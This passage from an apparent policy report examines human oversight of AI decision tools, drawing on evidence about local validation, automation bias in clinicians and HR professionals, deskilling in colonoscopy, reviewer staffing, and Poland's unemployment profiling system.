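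To check a system's accuracy, a deployer has to establish the right answers. For a scan, two radiologists can read the image without seeing the tool's finding. For a forecast, the deployer has to wait for the outcome. UC Davis Health in California built a model that predicts which patients will need unplanned hospital care within twelve months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the team checked it, using a year of patient data up to October 2021 and then the following year's admissions and emergency visits. Sometimes the deployer can never learn the answer. A bank, for example, cannot observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

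**Comparing error rates by subgroup.** An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. The UC Davis team compared predicted with actual hospital use by race and ethnicity, gender and location.

| Patients | Scans with a bleed | Bleeds the tool missed | Miss rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 2–14% |
| 65 and over | 40 | 7 | 18% | 9–32% |
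| All | 100 | 10 | 10% | 6–17% |

The tool missed more than three times the share of bleeds in older patients, but the ranges overlap and the difference could be chance. The sensible response is to collect more scans from older patients and warn the radiologists in the meantime. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would not see the difference, so it would have no reason to do either.

**Setting thresholds.** Many systems produce a score, and the deployer or provider chooses what score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms, so the right choice depends partly on how many alerts the staff can handle. The deployer also needs a threshold for deciding whether to launch, such as "we will not launch if the tool misses more than 8% of bleeds". It should write this down before it sees the results, because people who have spent a year preparing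 a launch will find reasons to accept 10%.

A deployer that keeps its test cases can rerun them after an update and list every case where the answer changed. The list is useful because two versions can have the same overall miss rate but miss different patients. The deployer also needs to repeat the test after changes on its own side, such as a new scanner or a redesigned claim form. Stored cases can't show the effect of a new scanner, so a hospital that installs one also has to add recent cases.

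### What local validation found in the Epic Sepsis Model

The outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model mentioned earlier was a local validation. Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 and their own definition of sepsis, which combined surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes and signs of organ dysfunction. By that definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It therefore missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (two-thirds), and 6,128 of the 6,971 stays it flagged (88%) were false alerts.

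The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given them timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic had reported much higher accuracy. A common measure is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. The result rose to 0.80 when the team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, so the choice of cut-off time may account for much of the disagreement. A score that rises once doctors have started to respond is accurate in a sense, but it comes too late to help them. A hospital that had only Epic's figures could not have known whether the scores rose early enough to be useful.

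These numbers come from one academic medical centre and an early version of the model. In October 2022, Casey Ross reported in the health news outlet STAT that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore don't show how accurate the current model is. Local training also makes local validation more important, because two hospitals may now run different models under the same name and neither can rely on the other's test.

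### How many US hospitals test their models

The most recent national figures on local testing are from 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed an American Hospital Association survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic health records. The table covers those hospitals.

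| Hospitals that | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch | not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |

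These percentages look higher than the 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias cited earlier, which come from a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey. The older figures nearly match the 2023 rows for "all or most models", so the study probably counted only hospitals that tested most of the models they used. Comparing its 61% with the 82% for 2024 overstates the rise in accuracy testing. On a like-for-like basis, accuracy testing rose by eight percentage points and bias testing by thirteen.

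Chang and colleagues used weighting to correct for the survey's 51% response rate. A "yes" could mean a careful study of thousands of patients or a quick look at fifty. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested for bias, although the questionnaire was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

Hospitals with more money are more likely to test their models. Chang and colleagues found that testing was more common at medium and large hospitals, in cities and suburbs, and in multi-hospital systems. It was less common at government-owned hospitals and at critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. Healthcare Dive reported that the *Health Affairs* study also found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that developed their own models, even though hospitals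 that build a model already know more about it than those that buy one. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals predicting risks to inpatients were more likely to test locally than those using models for outpatient follow-up.

A small hospital can still gather enough data for a useful check of a sepsis model, though finding an analyst to do the work is harder. If 7% of its patients develop sepsis, as at Michigan, 1,000 stays will include about 70 cases. That is enough to show that a model misses two-thirds of cases, with a margin of error of about eleven percentage points either way, but too few to compare subgroups with any confidence.

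Hospitals have also adopted tools that these figures do not cover. By 2025, 77% used generative AI, most often to write notes from recordings of consultations, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Of those hospitals, 85% used tools from third-party developers. There is no single correct version of a note to test against, so someone has to compare the note with the recording and judge which omissions matter.

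### Whether deployers should answer for what providers can see

Judging a small hospital or council by how well it knows a product whose inner workings it cannot examine may seem unfair. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, makes a similar argument. The committee found that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and they are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee believes responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and it wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator to bring this about.

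The survey of financial firms supports the committee's account of the facts. If three-quarters of respondents in a wealthy, closely supervised industry do not claim deep knowledge of the AI they buy, a district council is unlikely to do better. The committee's principle, however, still leaves a good deal of responsibility with the deployer, because the provider cannot see staffing or local conditions. A hospital found from its own patients' records that the sepsis model was missing cases.

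One reply to the committee is that deployers can close the gap by contract. A buyer that wants to oversee a system, and not merely to claim compensation when it fails, would ask for terms such as these:

- the right to run the system on its own cases before purchase and after every update, and to see the provider's test results by subgroup
- logs for each case, with the model version, for at least as long as people have to appeal against a decision
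- a fixed period of notice before any update that could change outputs, long enough to repeat the local test, and the right to keep the old version until then
- prompt warning of serious errors that other customers report

Providers already have all of this information or could easily collect it, but getting them to agree to share it is difficult. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables complained that AI vendors still don't understand the compliance duties of regulated firms, which slows negotiations, according to Financial Institutions News. Some expected switching providers to become harder as models become embedded in systems of AI agents, and a customer that cannot leave has little bargaining power. If banks struggle to get good terms, a rural hospital that depends on one supplier for its health records will probably have to sign the standard contract.

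The survey also gives reason to doubt that firms' current contracts tell them enough about the systems they buy. Wraight reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, yet 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual model checks to vendors' products. Many of these contracts may promise that the system works without giving the buyer any way to check. A provider that builds its product on another company's model may not have the necessary information either, in which case the buyer can't get it from the provider, whatever the contract says.

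Contracts therefore work well for large buyers but poorly for small ones. Some roundtable participants suggested minimum standards for companies that supply AI to the financial sector. Similar standards would help hospitals and councils more, because they could get logs and notice without negotiating for them. They would still have to run the local test, which needs their own cases and staff.

An assessor can check what information a particular deployer has by asking for the last update notice, the log entries for ten named cases and the results of the test that followed the update. If the contract entitles the deployer to all of these and it has never asked for them, the provider is not to blame for the missing information.

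## Whether the overseers are competent

An overseer can have the scan, the local error rates and the latest update notice and still accept a false finding. Article 26 of the AI Act will require overseers to have the "necessary" competence but does not define it. To apply this requirement, an assessor can split competence into three parts.

*Task knowledge* is the ability to do the work without the AI system. *Knowledge of the system's limits* means knowing what the system is for and where it tends to fail. *Error-spotting skill* is the ability to recognise wrong outputs during ordinary work while leaving correct ones alone. A caseworker who checks fraud scores on benefit claims needs all three.

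| Part of competence | What the caseworker can do | Evidence in the personnel file | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task knowledge | Decide a claim correctly without the score | Qualifications, years in the job | Accuracy on claims decided without the score |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Explain that the software often misjudges seasonal workers | Course attendance, quiz results | Correct predictions of where the software will fail |
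| Error-spotting skill | Notice that this claimant's score rests on last year's income | None | Results on claims where the score is known to be wrong |

Training records are evidence of the first two parts at most. A qualification shows that someone could once do the task, and a course quiz shows that they remembered the material. Neither tests them on a wrong output. In its guide to assessing AI literacy, IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance professionals, advises organisations to list the roles that involve AI, sort them into four training tiers and schedule refresher courses and reviews. IAPP also recommends teaching everyday users to identify and report problems, but the guide describes no test of whether they can.

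Regulators face the same difficulty, as Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. They can see that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person can override the system, which makes procedure "a poor proxy" for capability. Bauer's example is a trial with knee scans, published by Wang and colleagues in 2023.

### Forty clinicians and a knee-scan tool

Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, with a 14-day break in between. The researchers randomly chose who would start with the AI. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

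The published breakdown of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings makes it possible to separate the scans the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Correct diagnoses | AI right (91% of readings) | AI wrong (9% of readings) | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| Clinicians with the AI | 99% | 67% | 96% |

When the AI was wrong, the clinicians did worse with it than without it. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see a large improvement and miss this.

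The clinicians made 290 mistakes with AI assistance. In 132 of them (45.5%), the clinician had given the right diagnosis alone and a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, and Wang and colleagues attribute these to automation bias. That share is probably too high, because some people evidently answer differently the second time. In about 64 readings, clinicians went from a wrong answer alone to the right one despite wrong advice. Subtracting these leaves a net loss from wrong advice of about 68 correct diagnoses, or 23% of the mistakes.

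The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. An assessor therefore learns little by asking overseers whether they can spot errors.

Task knowledge did offer some protection. Wrong advice misled each sports medicine specialist 1.6 times on average, compared with 4.5 times for orthopaedic doctors without that training. But the doctors least able to oversee the tool also gained the most from it, because it corrected 36 mistakes for each non-specialist and only about four for each specialist.

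Radiologists did much worse in a mammography experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. When the suggestion was right, every group was correct about 80% of the time. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. The figures therefore show how far people may defer to advice they have learned to trust, but they can't be used to predict how many cancers a clinic would miss.

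### When a person improves on the AI

Single experiments like these can mislead, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, it expressed differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*.

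On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. Most deployers arrange human oversight of single outputs in the same way, so the negative effect is discouraging.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which one team used the same design for different tasks.

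| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The explanation proposed in the meta-analysis is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, spotting the AI's errors depends largely on knowing the task, and a course about AI cannot make up for a weak grasp of the job. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments being compared also differed in other ways. The knee-scan trial does not fit the pattern neatly either, because the AI was somewhat more accurate than the average clinician, yet the two together were more accurate than either alone.

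Buying a better model can make an organisation's overseers less useful, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system will tend to reject good outputs along with bad ones. Lower accuracy alone does not justify removing the reviewer, because average accuracy gives every error the same weight, and a benefits office may reasonably accept a few more small mistakes to avoid cutting off a family's income.

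Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

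### Overseers of a discriminatory system

It is harder to judge whether an output is wrong in hiring and lending than in diagnosing a torn knee ligament, because people first have to agree on what counts as wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in this harder setting.

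The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. One group worked alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

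The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

However, these people often overrode the model. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides gave applicants little protection against the model's bias.

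The payment rules make the result harder to interpret. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and in the researchers' checks the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%), so following it made financial sense. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of whether professionals can recognise discrimination than of what they do when nobody has told them to treat it as an error. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's view and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the model and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

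An employer could state in writing, for example, that a recommendation is faulty if it would change with the applicant's gender. It could also give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, as EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends.

### Whether training and better screens help

There is far more advice about improving oversight than evidence that the advice works. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of review articles, found that the reviews mostly recommend measures such as training and explanations without bringing together evidence of their effect.

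Simple warnings seem to be weak protection against wrong AI advice. Before the knee-scan trial, Wang and colleagues told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and cautioned them about diagnoses marked as low-confidence. Those diagnoses still misled them more often than others did. The trial had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites similar behaviour with chest X-rays, where clinicians, including some experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

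Explanations have a mixed record. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment by Jabbour and co-authors, who showed 572 US clinicians nine descriptions of hospital patients and tested whether image-based explanations helped them cope with a biased model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, says the biased model made the clinicians less accurate and the explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations than from AI that did not. But an explanation may just persuade people to accept more of the AI's advice, which raises average accuracy when the AI is usually right, without helping them catch its errors.

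Another approach is to hide the outputs most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the AI diagnosis for 16 of the 200 knee scans would have prevented 41.7% of the misled diagnoses and lost only 3.2% of the corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6%. They did not test this with clinicians, and they used the same data to choose which outputs to hide and to calculate the benefit, so the real gain would probably be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation from 2026, found that hiding outputs helped when the person was better at the task than the AI, but showing everything worked better when the AI was better. A deployer therefore has to know whether its overseers are better at the task than the AI before it decides to hide outputs.

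Professional training in the task gives the clearest protection in these studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging experiment, more advanced residents were far less susceptible to wrong AI estimates, although only 20 took part. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable group. Managers can consider years of practice when choosing overseers, since a two-hour course on AI cannot replace that experience.

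Overseers' confidence is a poor guide to their competence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians gave the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident when they used the AI, but their confidence did not track whether the AI was right.

### Loss of skill

If task knowledge protects people from an AI system's errors, an organisation has to worry about losing it. Someone who rarely does the work unaided may get worse at it, and the organisation needs the same skill if it has to fall back on working without the system.

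The best-known field evidence comes from four colonoscopy clinics in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

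The study cannot show that the AI caused the drop, because it only compared results before and after the AI was introduced and had no similar clinics without AI to compare with. The clinics' workload also grew. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that the workload might explain the drop (Science Media Centre España, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

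After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did *with* it. That is also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI, and so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed about the same, which is some reassurance about the most dangerous growths.

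### Experienced staff in real clinics

Laboratory volunteers know that their mistakes will hurt nobody, and they often see more AI errors in an hour than they would in a week at work, so it is reasonable to doubt that experienced doctors with real patients would behave the same way. If the Polish drop was a loss of skill, it weakens that doubt, because those doctors were treating real patients and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

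A Norwegian trial points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
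|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection differed significantly between the first and last phases. There is even some evidence that AI helps learners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better working independently, but the study included only six doctors.

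The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even then, it would be a problem for a hospital that plans to keep its tool and needs its doctors to cope on the day it fails. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a moderate loss among experienced doctors.

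Experienced doctors in Norway had no measurable benefit from the AI while they had access to it. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked the tool and failed to use it effectively. An overseer who ignores correct advice is also a problem, and a test that measures only gullibility would miss it.

Neither colonoscopy study recorded whether doctors rejected the software's false markings or noticed polyps that it failed to mark. Their results are therefore relevant to task knowledge and the fallback, but provide little evidence about error-spotting. In the experiments that did measure error-spotting, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it. A hospital that can test its senior staff should do so rather than assume that they are immune to wrong advice or have lost their skills.

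### A competence test that a deployer can run

A usable test borrows the design of the knee-scan trial and applies it to the deployer's own staff, system and cases.

A test of overseers should use recent local cases with the system's real outputs, including the kinds of error that local validation found. Obvious errors make the test too easy. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false AI finding. A deployer should also include cases where the AI missed something, because the overseer then has no alert to question.

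If half the outputs in a test are wrong, overseers soon grow suspicious and do better than they would at work. If only one in fifty is wrong, the test needs hundreds of cases. Planting test cases in live work avoids this trade-off.

The right answers for these cases can come from local validation. If the answer depends on a rule, as in hiring, the organisation must write the rule down first.

Overseers should judge the same cases once with the AI and once without, several weeks apart. Comparing each overseer's two answers on the cases the AI got wrong helps locate the problem.

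| Answer alone | Answer with the wrong AI output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The overseer caught the error |
| Right | Wrong | The overseer deferred to the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | The overseer lacks task knowledge |
| Wrong | Right | The overseer answers inconsistently |

An overseer who lacks task knowledge needs more training in the job or a different role. Practice with wrong AI outputs makes more sense for one who defers to the AI. The sepsis review recommends this practice, along with having clinicians form their own view before they look at the AI's. A single case is little evidence of either problem, so the pattern has to hold across many cases.

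The test should use the normal screen, the normal number of cases per hour and, if possible, the normal interruptions. In the knee-scan trial, clinicians spent 14 seconds on a scan when working alone and 9.4 seconds with the AI. Ten quiet minutes per case would show what overseers can do at their best, which may be far from what they do on a busy shift.

The test should separately report the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the *false override rate*, the share of correct outputs that they override. Both are needed because someone who rejects every output has a perfect detection rate but is useless as an overseer. As a sensible minimum standard, overseers should get at least as many of the AI's error cases right with the AI as they do alone. The knee-scan clinicians would have failed as a group, despite scoring 96% overall, because they got 67%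 of those cases right with the AI and 77% alone.

Practice cases must not reappear in the test. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply a similar rule when deciding how much of an AI system's work people should review: they choose the policy using one set of cases and check it on another. In their clinical auditing example, two AI systems with almost the same accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%) needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability target. An organisation that replaces one system with another of equal accuracy therefore can't assume its old oversight arrangements will still work.

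Stored cases are not enough to test a system that advises people during a conversation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had doctors conduct simulated consultations with a voice-based assistant, and measured diagnostic accuracy and over-reliance before any clinic used the assistant.

Overseers should retake the test after any update that changes the system's errors, and at regular intervals in between. Each retest should use new cases and include a round without the AI to reveal any loss of skill. The drop in Poland, if it was real, appeared within about three months of the clinics introducing the software, so a year is too long to wait before the first retest on a newly installed tool.

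## Whether overseers have the time and authority to disagree

An overseer who does well on a competence test may still approve wrong outputs at work because they have no time to examine them or because rejecting them causes trouble. The organisation controls both conditions, and an assessor can check them by reading rotas, targets and rules and by talking to staff.

### How many people the work needs

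Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,200 recommendations a day from an AI system, and a proper review of each one takes four minutes. Reviewing them all takes 80 hours a day. After meetings, phone calls and breaks, a caseworker may have six hours a day left for reviewing, so the agency needs 14 caseworkers (80 ÷ 6 = 13.3).

An assessor who knows the number of staff can turn the calculation round:

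minutes available per case = people × review hours per person × 60 ÷ cases per day

With five people, each case gets 1.5 minutes. That may be enough to read the recommendation and glance at the claim, but not to do the four-minute review. The agency could still truthfully write in its policy that a person reviews every case.

The agency could hire nine more people, use the system on fewer claims, or give 450 cases a full review and leave the other 750 unchecked. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts sampling when volumes are high (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). It warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. It therefore recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. If the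 agency refuses a claim that nobody has looked at, the refusal will usually count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The result depends heavily on the four-minute figure, so an assessor should ask where it came from. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets no standard time in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests that, before the system goes live, organisations go through the process several times with the reviewers to find out how long they need. As an example of how much tasks can differ, the EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

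Overriding a recommendation can take much longer than the average review. In the invented agency, accepting a recommendation might take three minutes and overriding one 13 minutes, because the caseworker has to phone the claimant and write down the reasons. If one case in ten needs an override, the average is four minutes. If a bad update raises the override rate to one in five, the average rises to five minutes and the agency needs 17 people instead of 14. An agency that staffed for the old average would run short of time just when the system was making more mistakes.

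Some real overseers have far less than 90 seconds. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes research on content moderators at a large social network, who typically got a few seconds to judge each post an algorithm had flagged. According to a 2017 paper on aviation cited by EDPS, time pressure can make automation bias worse.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Lack of time is not the only reason overseers stay silent. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. The staff who could correct it seldom did, although many were critical of it. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) explains that the government presented the software as a way to standardise assessments across the country and spend money more rationally.

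The software added up points for each person. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, describes 24 pieces of information, each worth zero to eight points. Some, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work, came from registration. Most of the others came from an interview in which the job centre's adviser chose from fixed answers on a screen. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers.

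The total score placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of active labour market programmes, which are meant to help them back into work, and deprived them of a right of appeal. The adviser's power to correct a profile was therefore an important safeguard.

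The advisers formally had the authority to disagree with the software. HIIG notes that the designers intended it to advise staff, who would make the final decision, but that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that staff went against the result "only rarely", without giving a percentage. The Polish labour ministry examined the changes staff made, and one of its evaluations, from 2014, is titled *Reasons for Changing the Assistance Profile* in translation.

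Staff made few corrections even though there are good reasons to think the scores were unsound. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of adjusting it to the results of analysis. These findings do not show how many individual profiles were wrong, but there were probably more than a few for staff to correct.

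### Why critical staff seldom said no

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why staff who distrusted the software still hesitated to override it. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's account of the study, the staff handbook stated that the system recorded any change, and staff feared punishment for errors. One adviser from the pilot also recalled that a trainer who had helped to design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves.

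EDPS adds that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

Fear of blame can lead advisers to accept outputs they think are probably wrong. Suppose a wrong override causes an adviser five times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance, because everyone blames the software for wrong acceptances. An adviser who wants to avoid trouble will then override only when at least five-sixths (83%) sure that the output is wrong, and will accept it when only 70% sure. A competence test would rate this adviser highly, because nobody is punished for disagreeing with the software in a test.

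Much of the earlier research attributed over-reliance on software to the limits of human thinking. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that the setting also matters and identifies four types of factor that shape oversight by frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The facts of the Polish case fit roughly under these headings.

| Type of factor | Examples from Poland |
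|---|---|
| Policy | Officially the score was advice, but the rules made profiles hard to change and the ministry monitored changes |
| Organisation | Managers discouraged or banned overrides, and advisers had too many clients |
| Professionalism | Some advisers treated the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis, while many let the computer decide |
| Technology | The interview offered only fixed answers, and the screen made it hard to judge whether a result suited the person |

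The distinction is useful because each type calls for a different remedy. A course on automation bias might encourage advisers to use their own judgement, but it would not help those whose manager had banned overrides. Hiring more advisers would ease the workload but not the fear of having to answer to the ministry. The research covers one system in one country, and the available findings do not show how much each factor contributed.

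### Workarounds that leave no record

Some advisers who disagreed with the software worked around it instead of openly overriding it. The 2022 study calls these workarounds "invisible discretionary practices". HIIG reports that some advisers adjusted the profile to match the unemployed person's expectations. An adviser could do this by choosing interview answers that produced the desired profile, and the system would then record an ordinary result that the adviser had accepted.

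This kind of workaround may help the person being profiled, but it deprives the organisation of information. The ministry would see a profile that staff had apparently accepted, and false answers would enter the data anyone would later use to check the formula. The workaround also treats people unequally, because the outcome depends on whether their adviser is willing to enter false answers.

An assessor can look for workarounds by checking whether staff changed answers after seeing a score, or whether one adviser chooses certain answers much more often than colleagues with similar clients. Neither pattern alone proves a workaround, since people also correct typing errors and specialise in certain clients. Interviews are likely to reveal more if staff trust that they are confidential.

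### The case for discouraging overrides

A manager could defend the Polish approach. If every adviser can change a profile at will, two people in the same situation may receive different help in different towns, which the software was supposed to prevent. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes that human reviewers have their own biases and that removing those biases can be a reason to use an algorithm. The recruitment and lending experiment described earlier supports this concern, because professionals overrode the model partly to suit their own preferences.

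But consistency is worth having only if the score is reasonably accurate, and research on the formula gives strong reason to doubt that it was. An organisation that wants staff to follow the score in nearly every case should say so, and stop claiming that staff judgement protects people from the score's errors. It would then need to protect them in other ways, such as with a better-tested formula and a real right of appeal.

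### How data protection authorities judge human intervention

A token review is not enough to take a decision out of Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority consulted on a draft of its guidance in March 2025 and published the final version in July. According to its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), time pressure and an unclear system can affect a decision. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final version, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), lists manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates.

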